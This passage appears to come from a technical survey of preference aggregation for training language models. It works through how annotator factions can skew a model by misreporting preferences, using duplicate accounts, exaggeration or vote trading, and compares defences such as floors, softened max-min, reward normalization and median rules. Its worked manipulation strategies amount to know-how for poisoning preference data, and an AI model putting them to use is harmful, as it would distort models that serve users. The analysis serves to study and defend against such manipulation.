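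Filters based on agreement can also change how honest people rate. In September 2022, Twitter (now X) began scoring raters by their impact. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), raters with minority viewpoints then moved towards the majority, and controversial posts attracted relatively less rating activity. Twitter changed owners that October, so the new scores may not explain the whole shift. If they do, a measure against bad raters led some minority raters to misreport their views, and the data would overstate how much raters agreed.

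### Whose preferences should count

All these controls require the developer to choose a target population before restoring each group's share, and people disagree about which population to choose.

Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect, and suggest that others speak for those who can't easily state a preference, such as small children and animals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) separates "shareholders", who include developers, regulators and users, from "stakeholders", who include anyone the system affects. A government might prefer to count only citizens. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts all these answers with leaving the decision to ethics experts, and notes that RLHF is compatible with both.

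Critics of the democratic view say that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, notes that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. It adds that in practice "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whichever people the annotation budget happened to cover. That is a good objection to most current datasets, but a developer could answer it with better sampling. A majority could still endorse discrimination even if everyone in the world took part.

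The choice of population determines what counts as abuse. Suppose the 55 to 45 split describes the model's users, but residents of the city favour B by 65 to 35. If everyone reports honestly and the developer uses a weighted average, C is the right result for users and B is the right result for residents. Suppose a drivers' association then persuades 500 suburban members to register, and each uses one account and answers honestly. If the developer wants to represent everyone affected by a ban, these members have a legitimate claim to take part, although they may still get too much weight because they volunteered. If only residents count, the members are outsiders influencing the result. A developer who wants expert judgement on transport would have little use for answers from these members or from most residents.

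Whether unequal weights are appropriate also depends on the annotators' role. Conitzer and colleagues observe that voting rules normally treat all voters alike, but that a developer might reasonably give experienced evaluators more say. Extra weight for expertise makes sense if the aim is accuracy. If annotators represent the public, it looks like favouritism, and a faction would have good reason to collect whatever credentials earn the extra weight. Duplicate accounts are an abuse on any of these views, because nobody argues that a person should count more than once just for registering repeatedly.

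The decision also does not stay settled. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests consulting affected populations periodically, since laws and attitudes change. Regular rounds would let a developer undo a result that a faction had captured, but they would also favour groups that can mobilize their members every time, which are often the same factions.

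## Floors, softened max-min and rescaled rewards

Checks on who takes part don't stop a genuine annotator from exaggerating, so a developer may also want to change the training objective. Several rules lie between averaging, which lets a large group override a small one, and max-min, which lets a group gain by appearing badly served. The examples below again leave out the drift penalty unless noted.

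### Floors under the average

One option is to maximize the weighted average while guaranteeing every group a minimum utility $b$:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_k w_k\, U_k(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_k(\pi) \ge b \;\text{ for every } k$$

$U_k(\pi)$ is the expected reward of group $k$. If both groups in the running example are honest, C wins and each group gets 0.6, so a floor of 0.3 changes nothing.

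If the larger group reports C at 0.5, plain averaging would choose A and give that group a utility of 1. With the floor, the policy has to choose C half of the time to keep the smaller group at 0.3, so the larger group gets only 0.8. If the smaller group reports C at 0.45 instead, A again has the highest average, and the policy must choose C two thirds of the time to bring the smaller group's reported utility up to 0.3. That group's true utility is then 0.4, compared with 0.6 if it had reported honestly.

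The next table shows what happens to the same two lies as the floor rises. Each cell gives the larger group's true utility first.

| Floor | Larger group reports C at 0.5 | Smaller group reports C at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.73, 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.73, 0.40 | 0.64, 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.64 |

A higher floor leaves the larger group less to gain. But at a floor of 0.5, the smaller group starts to gain by lying, because C no longer appears to meet the floor and the policy has to add some B. If the larger group is honest, the smaller group cannot gain this way at any floor up to 0.4.

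A group can exploit a floor when it binds, meaning that the policy would fall below it without the constraint. The rule must then give the group a fixed amount of reported utility, so a group that understates its utility receives more. The smaller group has little reason to do this at a floor of 0.3, since it already gets twice that by reporting honestly. But if the population splits 99 to 1, the same floor binds even when everyone is honest, and the dissenter gets exactly 0.3. By reporting C at 0.45, the dissenter raises this by a third, to 0.4, while each of the other 99 people drops from 0.80 to 0.73. The same lie reduced the utility of a group of 45% by a third.

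Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works by changing the weights, since the best policy under the constraint also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum with weights $w_k + \eta_k$, where $\eta_k$ is zero unless group $k$'s floor binds. At a floor of 0.5, the smaller group's lie raises its weight from 0.45 to 0.60. They also show that each further increase in the floors lowers average welfare by at least as much as the one before. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a related result for choosing whose preferences to collect on a limited budget. It shows that some set of fixed group weights gives the highest mean utility among allocations that meet every subgroup's minimum.

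The developer has to find the extra weights by trial during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method, which alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. A constraint's weight rises while the policy violates the constraint and otherwise falls, but never below zero. A group that keeps appearing below its floor therefore keeps gaining weight.

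If the groups' reports make it impossible to meet all the floors at once, the weights never converge. With a floor of 0.55, the smaller group can cause this by reporting C at 0.45, because no policy then appears to give both groups more than about 0.52. If the developer responds by lowering the floor to the highest level that both groups can reach, the rule becomes max-min again, and the smaller group gets 0.65.

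### Choosing the level of a floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several levels for the floor. It could ensure that nobody does worse than under a model that chooses at random, or that nobody loses more than a set fraction of the most they could gain. It could also equal the max-min value, or match what each person would get from a lottery that picks one participant and follows that person's preferences. Someone who multiplies all their reported preferences by ten can move only the max-min floor. With the other three, the person's measured welfare and their floor scale together, so the constraint stays the same.

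In the running example, the lottery would give A 55% of the time and B 45%, so the floors are 0.55 for the larger group and 0.45 for the smaller. By lying about C, the larger group can then reach at most 0.70 and the smaller group about 0.63. The weakness of this floor is that it depends on headcount, so eleven duplicate accounts would raise the smaller group's floor to about 0.50.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds when the model answers, not during training. It argues that once a response is harmless enough, for example, a higher harmlessness score may not make people like it more. It suggests estimating the threshold from GPT-4's judgements and refining it with human feedback where available. That seems sensible for a quality that most people judge similarly. But if the feedback comes from a group with a stake in the answer, that group helps set its own threshold.

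Thresholds on single responses are riskier than floors on a group's average. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, counts one reward only when another reaches a threshold. In tests on mathematical reasoning, the threshold protected the more important objective better than a larger weight did. Suppose a developer used the same method to protect the smaller group, counting the larger group's reward only for responses that the smaller group scores at 0.3 or more. If everyone reports honestly, C still wins. But if the smaller group reports a score of 0.29 for C, the larger group's support for C no longer counts, and B, the smaller group's first choice, wins.

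### Softening the minimum

Max-min gives full weight to whichever group is worst off, however small the difference. A softened version shifts the weight gradually:

$$V_\tau(\pi) = -\tau \log \sum_k w_k\, e^{-U_k(\pi)/\tau}$$

Here $w_k$ is the group's share of the population and $\tau$ is a temperature. The rule approaches the weighted average at a very high temperature and max-min at a temperature near zero. *DARC* (2026) uses the same formula with equal shares to choose between responses a model has already written, which lowers the scores of responses that people disagree about.

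When training improves $V_\tau$, each group counts in proportion to

$$\lambda_k = \frac{w_k\, e^{-U_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-U_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a group with a 1% share reports a utility one unit below everyone else's. At a temperature of 0.5, its share is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and it gets 7% of the weight. At a temperature of 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the group gets over 99%.

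The single dissenter in the 99-to-1 case is in this position when the policy always gives A. At a temperature of 0.5, the dissenter's weight of 7% is too small to change the outcome, so the dissenter still gets nothing. The policy gives C only when the temperature falls below about 0.24. At 0.1, it gives C 58% of the time, and this mix of answers is worth 0.35 to the dissenter and 0.77 to everyone else.

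Under this formula, doubling a group's share relative to the others has the same effect on the weights as lowering its reported utility by $\tau \ln 2$, which is 0.35 at a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5 but only 0.07 at 0.1. A developer who expects duplicate accounts should therefore prefer a low temperature, and one who expects exaggerated complaints should prefer a high one.

In the table below, one group in the original 55-to-45 population reports C at 0.41 while the other reports honestly. This is close to the lying group's best lie under most of these rules. When both groups are honest, each gets 0.60 in every row.

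| Rule | Larger group's utility if it lies | Smaller group's utility if it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Softened, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Softened, temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Nash product | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Softened, temperature 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Max-min | 0.66 | 0.66 |

At a temperature of 1, the smaller group gains nothing by understating the value of C, and the larger group gains about a third of what it would gain under averaging. This is a better compromise than any floor in the earlier table, but it depends on the groups being nearly equal in size. At the same temperature, the 1% minority would have no protection.

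### Power means and other intermediate rules

The Nash product belongs to another family of rules, the power means. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) defines them for equal shares. With population shares, the formula is

$$M_p(\pi) = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, U_k(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. At $p = 0$ it becomes the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' utilities after raising each to the power of the group's share. All utilities must be positive, so the developer again has to choose a zero point. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the Nash product reduces the influence of people whose values are much higher than everyone else's.

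The exponent $p$ determines whether a group gains influence by scaling up its reported utilities. Multiplying them all by ten increases the group's influence when $p$ is above zero and reduces it when $p$ is below zero. It has no effect under the Nash product, which is a good reason to choose that rule. But the Nash product gives very small groups only nominal protection. In the 99-to-1 case it gives C 2.5% of the time, so the dissenter gets 0.015.

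Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, train policies for the average, the Nash product and the minimum, and prove bounds on how far each policy can fall short of the best one when data is limited. These bounds cover estimation error but not a faction's lie, which more data would only confirm.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a generalized Gini function, which sorts utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. This caps the weight a group can gain by reporting low utility. With two groups, however, a lying group still gets the same 0.66 as under max-min, even when the weights are 0.55 for the worse-off group and 0.45 for the better-off one. The weights switch as soon as the groups' reported utilities change order, so the policy settles where those utilities are equal.

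*Projection Optimization* lets each group have its own target, a set of outcomes it would accept, and can minimize the weighted sum of squared distances to those targets. Because the distances are squared, a group twice as far from its target has twice the influence on the next update. If groups could set their own targets, a group that named an unreachable one would keep this advantage throughout training.

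### Rescaling rewards before combining them

Most of these rules use the sizes of reported rewards without adjusting them. Under averaging, this let the smaller group get B by multiplying its reward gaps by 1.83. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same effect for two training signals added at their original scales.

The crudest defence is clipping, where the developer lowers every reward above 1 to 1. The smaller group can then no longer claim that B is worth 1.4. But if the group multiplies its values by 1.83, B and C both exceed 1 and are clipped to the same value, so the developer can no longer tell that the group prefers B to C.

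Range normalization keeps that information. It sets each group's worst response to 0 and its best to 1:

$$\tilde r_k(y) = \frac{r_k(y) - \min_{y'} r_k(y')}{\max_{y'} r_k(y') - \min_{y'} r_k(y')}$$

After rescaling, multiplying every reward by 1.83 has no effect. If the smaller group raises only its reward for B, to 1.4, the change backfires because rescaling lowers its reward for C to only 0.43, and A wins under a weighted average.

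None of this prevents a group from reporting a false value for the compromise, C. In the running example, every report about C leaves the group's best response at 1 and its worst at 0, so range normalization doesn't change the false values. Under averaging, the larger group can still report C at 0.5 and get A. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help either, because this lie changes the standard deviation of the larger group's three values by less than 1%.

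Range normalization can also hurt an honest group that very strongly dislikes one response. If the responses include the rude refusal from the max-min example, which the smaller group values at −1, rescaling halves all of that group's reward gaps. This halves the group's effective weight, so A beats C under a weighted average.

### Normalization inside the training loop

Some training algorithms rescale rewards automatically. Group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek used for its R1 models, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here "group" means a set of responses, not people, and the method is unrelated to group-robust preference optimization.

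Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive how this rescaling affects the trained policy. With two responses per sample, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so only the order of their rewards matters. With very large samples, the algorithm effectively divides the reward by its standard deviation under the current policy. As the policy concentrates on one response, that deviation shrinks and the drift penalty has less influence.

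Their formulas imply that a tiny lead in reward can decide the outcome. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 0.01, the reference model gives each half of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Standard RLHF would produce A about 55% of the time. With this normalization, the figure is about 98% for samples of two and 99.9% for very large ones, although the drift penalty also differs somewhat in form. A faction would therefore only have to tip the combined reward slightly in its favour. Vojnovic and Yun note that subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation restores the reward term of standard RLHF. Their paper is purely theoretical, considers a single reward and does not address strategic annotators.

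Normalizing the combined reward also does not stop a group from gaining influence by stretching its reward scale, because the inflated values are already in the sum. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the largest accounts for 91% of the variance that sets the common scale. To avoid this, *MO-GRPO* (2025) adjusts each reward by its own variance so that all contribute evenly. Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately within every sample before adding them. They tested this on tool use, mathematics and code, where nobody had an incentive to misreport.

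Normalizing each annotator group's scores separately has a drawback: with samples of two, the method becomes a weighted majority vote on each pair. If a sample contains only A and C, the larger group's normalized scores are the exact opposite of the smaller group's, whatever value between 0 and 1 either group reports for C. Because the larger group has a weight of 0.55, training favours A over C even if everyone is honest. The larger group no longer needs to lie about C, because how much the smaller group values C has no effect on the result.

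Equal scales don't guarantee equal influence either. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on whichever objective is easiest, regardless of the weights, so a faction with a simple demand might have more influence than its weight suggests. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that a normalized reward's influence also depends on how often it differs between the responses in a sample. A group could exploit this by reporting a slight preference on every prompt, since normalization would make each one count as much as a strong preference.

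### Normalizing by a group's own history

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a study from Apple, compare each reward with the past rewards of the same cluster of users:

$$\tilde A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

$R$ is the reward for a response, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards seen so far for cluster $p$. The aim is to stop users who are easy to please from dominating those who are hard to please.

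In the main test, a model predicted which film a user would watch next, using the histories of about 6,000 people. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with ordinary normalization to 75.7%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. The gain disappeared when people were assigned to clusters at random, so it depends on accurate clusters. The rewards came from films people had actually watched, and the researchers did not test strategic reports.

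This kind of normalization cancels the effect of reporting uniformly low rewards, because the group's average falls by the same amount. It also cancels the effect of stretching all rewards by the same factor. But a faction can still choose where its reported preferences vary. Suppose there are 20 equally common topics, and the faction answers at random on all of them except cars. Its fitted rewards then vary on only one topic in 20, so its standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation makes its preferences about cars count about 4.5 times as much. If a developer averaged the groups' rewards after this rescaling, a faction of slightly over 25% could make B beat C, although it would give up its influence on the other 19 topics.

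A developer could keep separate statistics for each topic, but a small group may supply too few answers per topic for a stable estimate. In the film experiment, a version that calculated each cluster's statistics from a single training batch reached only 73.7% accuracy, which the researchers attribute to having too few examples from rare clusters.

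## Median rules and the cost of making honesty the best strategy

Floors, softened objectives and rescaled rewards reduce what a group can gain by lying, but most of them don't eliminate that gain. A median can remove the incentive to lie, because it depends on how many people are on each side of it, not on how far away they are. But a median doesn't account for how much people care, and it is guaranteed to remove the incentive only under conditions that a language model may not meet.

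### Positions on a line

Suppose annotators disagree only about how long answers should be. Each has an ideal length, on a scale that starts at 0, and is less satisfied the further the model's answers are from that length in either direction. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked.

If one person's ideal is 0 and another's is 1, the midpoint, 0.5, minimizes the largest distance between the model and either ideal, so it is the max-min choice. But if the person at 1 claims to want 2, the midpoint moves to 1, which is exactly what they want, and the other person ends up twice as far from their ideal.

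If a third person joins with an ideal of 0.4, the median of the three ideals is 0.4, and the person at 1 cannot raise it. Reporting 2 or 200 doesn't change the median, because their report was already above 0.4. They can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which takes it further from their ideal. Similarly, the person at 0 can only raise the median, which takes it further from theirs. The person at 0.4 already has what they want.

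Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a condition that helps explain the difference. In their setting, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite outcome from a menu of those they could bring about, given everyone else's reports. With the others at 0 and 0.4, a person at 1 can move the median anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and reporting honestly gives them 0.4, the best of these. Under the midpoint rule, the same person can bring about any outcome from 0.2 upwards, including 1, but reporting honestly gives them only 0.5.

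The strategyproof rules on a line are the median and close variants of it. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules that treat all voters alike and never choose an outcome when another would suit everyone better. He proved that every such rule that is also strategyproof adds some fixed ballots to the real ones, fewer than there are voters, and takes the median. Later writers call these fixed ballots phantom votes.

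Phantom votes give a developer some control over how many annotators it takes to change the model. Suppose 101 annotators each report an ideal answer length, and the developer adds 20 phantom votes at the model's current length. The median of the 121 votes then rises only if at least 61 annotators want longer answers, so a faction needs about 60% of the annotators instead of a bare majority. An honest majority faces the same threshold, and the developer's chosen default counts as much as the votes of 20 annotators.

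Adding phantom votes at the ends of the scale turns the median into a quantile. With 100 annotators, 90 phantoms at the bottom and nine at the top, the median is the tenth-lowest reported ideal. Quantiles of people's ideal positions are therefore strategyproof. The lower-quantile rules for reward models don't inherit this property, because they take quantiles of the scores for each response, and annotators care about which response wins, not its score.

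The median minimizes the total distance from everyone's ideal, so making honesty the best strategy doesn't increase that total. It can increase the largest distance, though. With ideals at 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0 and the largest distance is 1, while choosing the midpoint would reduce it to 0.5. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate mechanism design without money*, proved tight limits on how well strategyproof rules can do by either measure. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a largest distance of less than twice the minimum.

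Suppose a strategyproof rule always kept the largest distance below twice the minimum. With people at 0 and 1, it would have to choose a point $y$ strictly between them, because at either end the largest distance is 1, which is twice the minimum. With people at 0 and $y$, it would have to choose a point strictly between 0 and $y$. But then the person at $y$ could get $y$ exactly by claiming to be at 1, so the rule would not be strategyproof.

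The median achieves this factor of two for the worst-off person, but so do much less appealing rules. In lecture slides on the result, Shah lists always choosing the lowest report and always obeying the same person.

Choosing at random improves the guarantee. One rule picks the lowest report a quarter of the time, the highest a quarter of the time and the midpoint otherwise, which makes the expected largest distance 1.5 times the smallest possible. If one person wants 0, a person at 1 who claims to want 2 still pulls the midpoint to 1, but now risks getting answers of length 2. Their expected distance is 0.5 whether they lie or not.

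### What strategyproofness can cost

The possible responses to a prompt rarely lie on a line. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without some such structure, any strategyproof training method with $k$ annotators will in the worst case achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare, defined here as the average of the annotators' utilities.

Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. The theorem covers voting rules that don't use chance and let voters rank the candidates in any order. If such a rule is strategyproof and can elect at least three different candidates, it must be a dictatorship, meaning the same voter's favourite always wins.

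Kleine Buening and colleagues build the voting rule by making each candidate a response with its own feature, so an annotator's opinion of one response implies nothing about their opinion of the others. Each voter becomes an annotator who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0, with tiny differences that preserve the ranking. The voting rule elects whichever response the trained policy gives. If the training method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too, so the voting rule either has a dictator or can elect at most two candidates.

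Both possibilities can produce very bad results. Suppose annotator 1 of 100 is the dictator and likes response $a$ best and $b$ second, while the other 99 like $b$ best and $a$ least. The policy gives $a$, with a total value of about 1, although the total for $b$ would be almost 100. If the rule can choose only two responses, all 100 annotators may agree that two others are the best, and the policy will still give them something nearly worthless.

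Randomizing doesn't fix the method. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose each of the 100 annotators has a different favourite that nobody else wants, but they all share a second choice, worth almost 1 to each. Picking the second choice would give a total of nearly 100. A randomly chosen dictator picks their own favourite instead, for a total of about 1. A rule with two fixed candidates could pick the second choice, but if there are enough responses that could be the shared second choice, at least one of them has almost no chance of being one of the two candidates.

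The damage therefore comes from giving up compromises. In the running example, following one randomly chosen annotator would give an average utility of 0.505, compared with 0.60 for the compromise, C. This 16% loss is far from the worst case because C is worth only 0.6 to each group and each favourite pleases about half of the population.

"Worst case" means that for every strategyproof method, there is at least one set of responses and preferences on which it does this badly. The theorem doesn't show how often such cases arise among real annotators. The loss would remain even if the developer knew every reported reward exactly, so it doesn't come from limited data. The bound cannot be made stricter, because following a random annotator always achieves at least $1/k$ of the best total if no response has a negative value to anyone. This holds because each annotator has a $1/k$ chance of getting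 their favourite.

A developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming more about preferences and responses, as Moulin did, by tolerating small gains from lying, or by doing both, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do.

### The pessimistic median algorithm

Their algorithm describes each response by $d$ features and assumes that annotator $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta_i$. It has four steps:

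1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately, by finding the weights that make that person's own $n$ comparisons most probable.
2. Build a confidence set $C_i$ around each estimate, which should contain the weights behind the person's answers. The set is narrow where the comparisons reveal a lot about the weights and wide where they reveal little.
3. Pick one set of weights from each confidence set and take the median of every feature's weight across annotators. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a range of medians.
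4. Choose the policy that does best under whichever of those medians is worst for it.

If $z_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ produces, the result is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta_1 \in C_1, \dots, \theta_k \in C_k} \big\langle \mathrm{med}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k),\, z_\pi \big\rangle$$

An invented example shows the effect of the pessimism. Five annotators have estimated weights of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 on formality, which the policy can set anywhere from −1 to +1. The median is 0.1, but if each estimate could be off by 0.3, the true median could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, so more formality might help or hurt. The algorithm therefore sets formality to 0, where it can do no harm. If enough comparisons are collected to reduce the possible error to 0.05, the true median must be positive, and the algorithm sets formality to +1.

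The guarantee of honesty also assumes that the policy can set each feature anywhere between its lowest and highest value, regardless of the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who wants more formality but loses the vote gains nothing by claiming to want it ten times as much, and one who wins has no reason to lie.

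The median also defeats the attack in which one person overturned the wishes of 100 others by claiming to care intensely about an irrelevant feature. The other 100 give that feature a weight of zero, so its median weight stays at zero.

With limited data, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, because errors in the estimates can flip the sign of a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ can gain no more than

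$$c \cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\kappa_i$ is large if the annotator's comparisons reveal little about some policy that the training could produce. The comparisons have to cover all such policies, not only the best one, because a lie could make any of them the result. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons from each annotator.

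Annotators cannot change $\kappa_i$ through their answers, since it depends only on which responses they compare. But annotators who choose their own prompts can choose comparisons that leave the bound loose.

The remaining incentive, to exaggerate, is fairly harmless here, although exaggeration let a group take over the outcome under averaging. An annotator's best strategy keeps the sign of every weight but may exaggerate its size, which makes the algorithm less likely to get the sign wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the algorithm's welfare guarantee still holds when annotators do this.

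That guarantee limits how far average utility can fall below the best possible level. Leaving out the constants and writing $\kappa^*$ for how poorly the annotators' comparisons cover the best policy, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^* \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

As the number of annotators grows, the loss from using a median instead of an average (the left-hand term) shrinks, but the loss from estimation error (the right-hand term) grows. A developer who doubles the number of annotators needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the right-hand term steady.

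With enough annotators and enough data from each, the policy approaches the one with the highest average utility. This doesn't contradict the $1/k$ result, because its proof uses competing responses. A policy that gives one response more often has to give the others less often, so it cannot set their features independently.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The data requirement alone would rule out many reward models. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 4,096 features in its last layer. For $\sqrt{d/n}$ to fall to 0.1, each annotator would have to supply about 410,000 comparisons, and the constant and the coverage factor would raise that number further. With 20 features, each annotator would need 2,000 comparisons, which a paid annotator could manage, but the developer would have to describe everything people like or dislike about a response with 20 numbers.

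The loss from using a median disappears in large samples only if the median and average weights in the population are equal. The proof assumes that annotators' weights are independent draws from one distribution, so the sample's median and average approach that distribution's. Suppose 55% of annotators slightly dislike warnings in medical answers, with a weight of −0.1, and 45% badly want them, with a weight of 1. The median is −0.1, so the policy minimizes warnings. If the feature runs from −1 to +1, this gives an average utility of −0.395, while maximizing warnings would give +0.395. Recruiting more annotators from the same population wouldn't remove this loss.

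The assumption that a policy can set every feature independently is the hardest to defend. A model cannot make an answer both very short and very detailed, and it cannot both recommend and oppose a ban on cars. If features constrain each other, a median rule can reward lying. Suppose three annotators value the running example's responses as follows, and the developer picks the response with the highest median value.

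| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Median, honest reports | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Median if annotator 1 reports C at 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

When everyone reports honestly, B wins and annotator 1 gets nothing. Annotator 1 can make C win, and get 0.6, by overrating it. The policy can raise C's share only by lowering B's, so a lie about C also changes B's share.

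Median voting extends more naturally to separate decisions. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends Moulin's phantom votes to several dimensions when preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one dimension doesn't depend on the others. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply a similar idea to prompts. For each prompt with two possible answers, their rule reduces each annotator's preferences to a vote for one answer and uses the votes to choose between them. Annotators gain nothing by exaggerating, because a vote doesn't record how strongly they prefer an answer.

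Wojtowicz and colleagues also avoid the need to set features independently. They prove that one model can give everyone the same expected utility as deciding each prompt separately, or come as close to it as the developer likes. But their rule covers only choices between two answers, so it can't select a compromise such as C, and it assumes that the developer already knows each annotator's reported preferences exactly. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead deal with noisy comparisons.

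The evidence for the pessimistic median algorithm consists of proofs, not experiments with language models. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) offers the nearest practical comparison, though for a simpler median. In its model, workers repeatedly report how likely one answer is to be correct, for example about whether a road is congested, and the platform later learns the truth from road sensors. Workers may misreport to gain influence or pay.

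Hao and Duan prove that the median of the reports keeps doing worse than the most accurate worker, even when everyone is honest, because it never gives that worker full weight. Its regret, the accumulated error relative to that worker, grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Their alternative raises or lowers each worker's weight according to past accuracy. They prove that it keeps workers truthful and that its regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also report that it beat the benchmark schemes in fine-tuning experiments on real datasets.

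This is a good argument against medians when someone can check the answers. It doesn't apply to a question like whether a city should ban cars, because no measurement can show which annotators were right.

### Trading votes

Strategyproofness protects against a person who lies alone. Group-strategyproofness is a stronger property that also covers factions. In *Mechanism Design without Money*, Fotakis defines a rule as group-strategyproof if, whenever a group of people coordinate false reports, at least one of them fails to gain.

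Hao and Duan note that the median on a line has this property. If a faction's members have ideals on both sides of the median, moving it in either direction hurts some of them. If their ideals are all on one side, they can only push the median further from those ideals. For example, a faction that wants answers longer than the median already has all its votes on the longer side, so exaggerating its preference does not move the median.

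With two or more features, people can trade votes. Suppose the policy can promote or argue against cycling and, separately, promote or argue against vegetarian food. Each feature is +1 or −1, and three annotators have the following weights.

| | Cycling | Vegetarian food | Utility if all are honest | Utility after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
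| Annotator 3 | −3 | −3 | 6 | −6 |

If everyone reports honestly, both medians are −1 and the policy argues against both causes. Annotators 1 and 2 each win the vote they care less about and lose the one they care more about. If they agree to report positive weights on both features, both medians become positive and the policy promotes both causes. They each gain 1 and annotator 3 loses 12, so the total falls from 5 to −5.

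Annotator 3 cannot prevent this because they have already voted against both causes. The traders' incentive to cheat each other is the only remaining protection. The next table lists annotator 1's utility first in each cell.

| | Annotator 2 honest | Annotator 2 keeps the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 honest | −0.5, −0.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Annotator 1 keeps the deal | −2.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Annotator 1 does better by answering honestly whatever annotator 2 does, as strategyproofness requires. Two strangers would therefore struggle to keep each other to the deal. An organization that can check its members' answers could enforce the deal by giving them an answer sheet, and one person who controls both accounts could carry it out alone.

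Keeping each annotator's answers secret, as in a secret ballot, would make such checks harder. Secrecy would work less well against two large blocs, each with a third of the annotators, because they could judge from the finished model whether the other side kept its promise. If the model promotes cycling but not vegetarian food, the vegetarians know that the cyclists broke the deal and can retaliate in the next round of training. Two blocs can also trade votes when voting is prompt by prompt, as easily as they can on features.

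Phantom votes can block a trade. If there are three annotators and the developer adds two phantom votes against each cause, a positive median requires three of the five ballots to be positive, and the traders have only two. But a cause then needs unanimous support from the annotators, so the model could almost never move from its default.

Some trades also raise total utility. If annotator 3 had weights of only −0.1 on each feature, both causes would still lose under honest reporting, and total utility would be −0.8. The trade would raise it to 0.8. A median doesn't reflect how much people care, and trading votes can restore some of that information.

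A faction with more than half of the annotators doesn't need to trade, because its honest votes already decide every feature on which its members agree. It can impose a mild preference on a minority that cares far more. Even a faction of 10% can decide a feature if the other annotators split more evenly than about 56 to 44. Because the policy jumps from one extreme to the other when the median changes sign, a few extra votes on such a feature can reverse the model's behaviour.

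## Charging groups for the influence they exert

A median doesn't reflect how much people care, but the welfare-maximizing average does. A developer can keep the average and charge participants for their influence, making exaggeration too expensive to be worthwhile. This works only if the developer can bill the participants and they don't coordinate with each other.

### Paying for the loss to others

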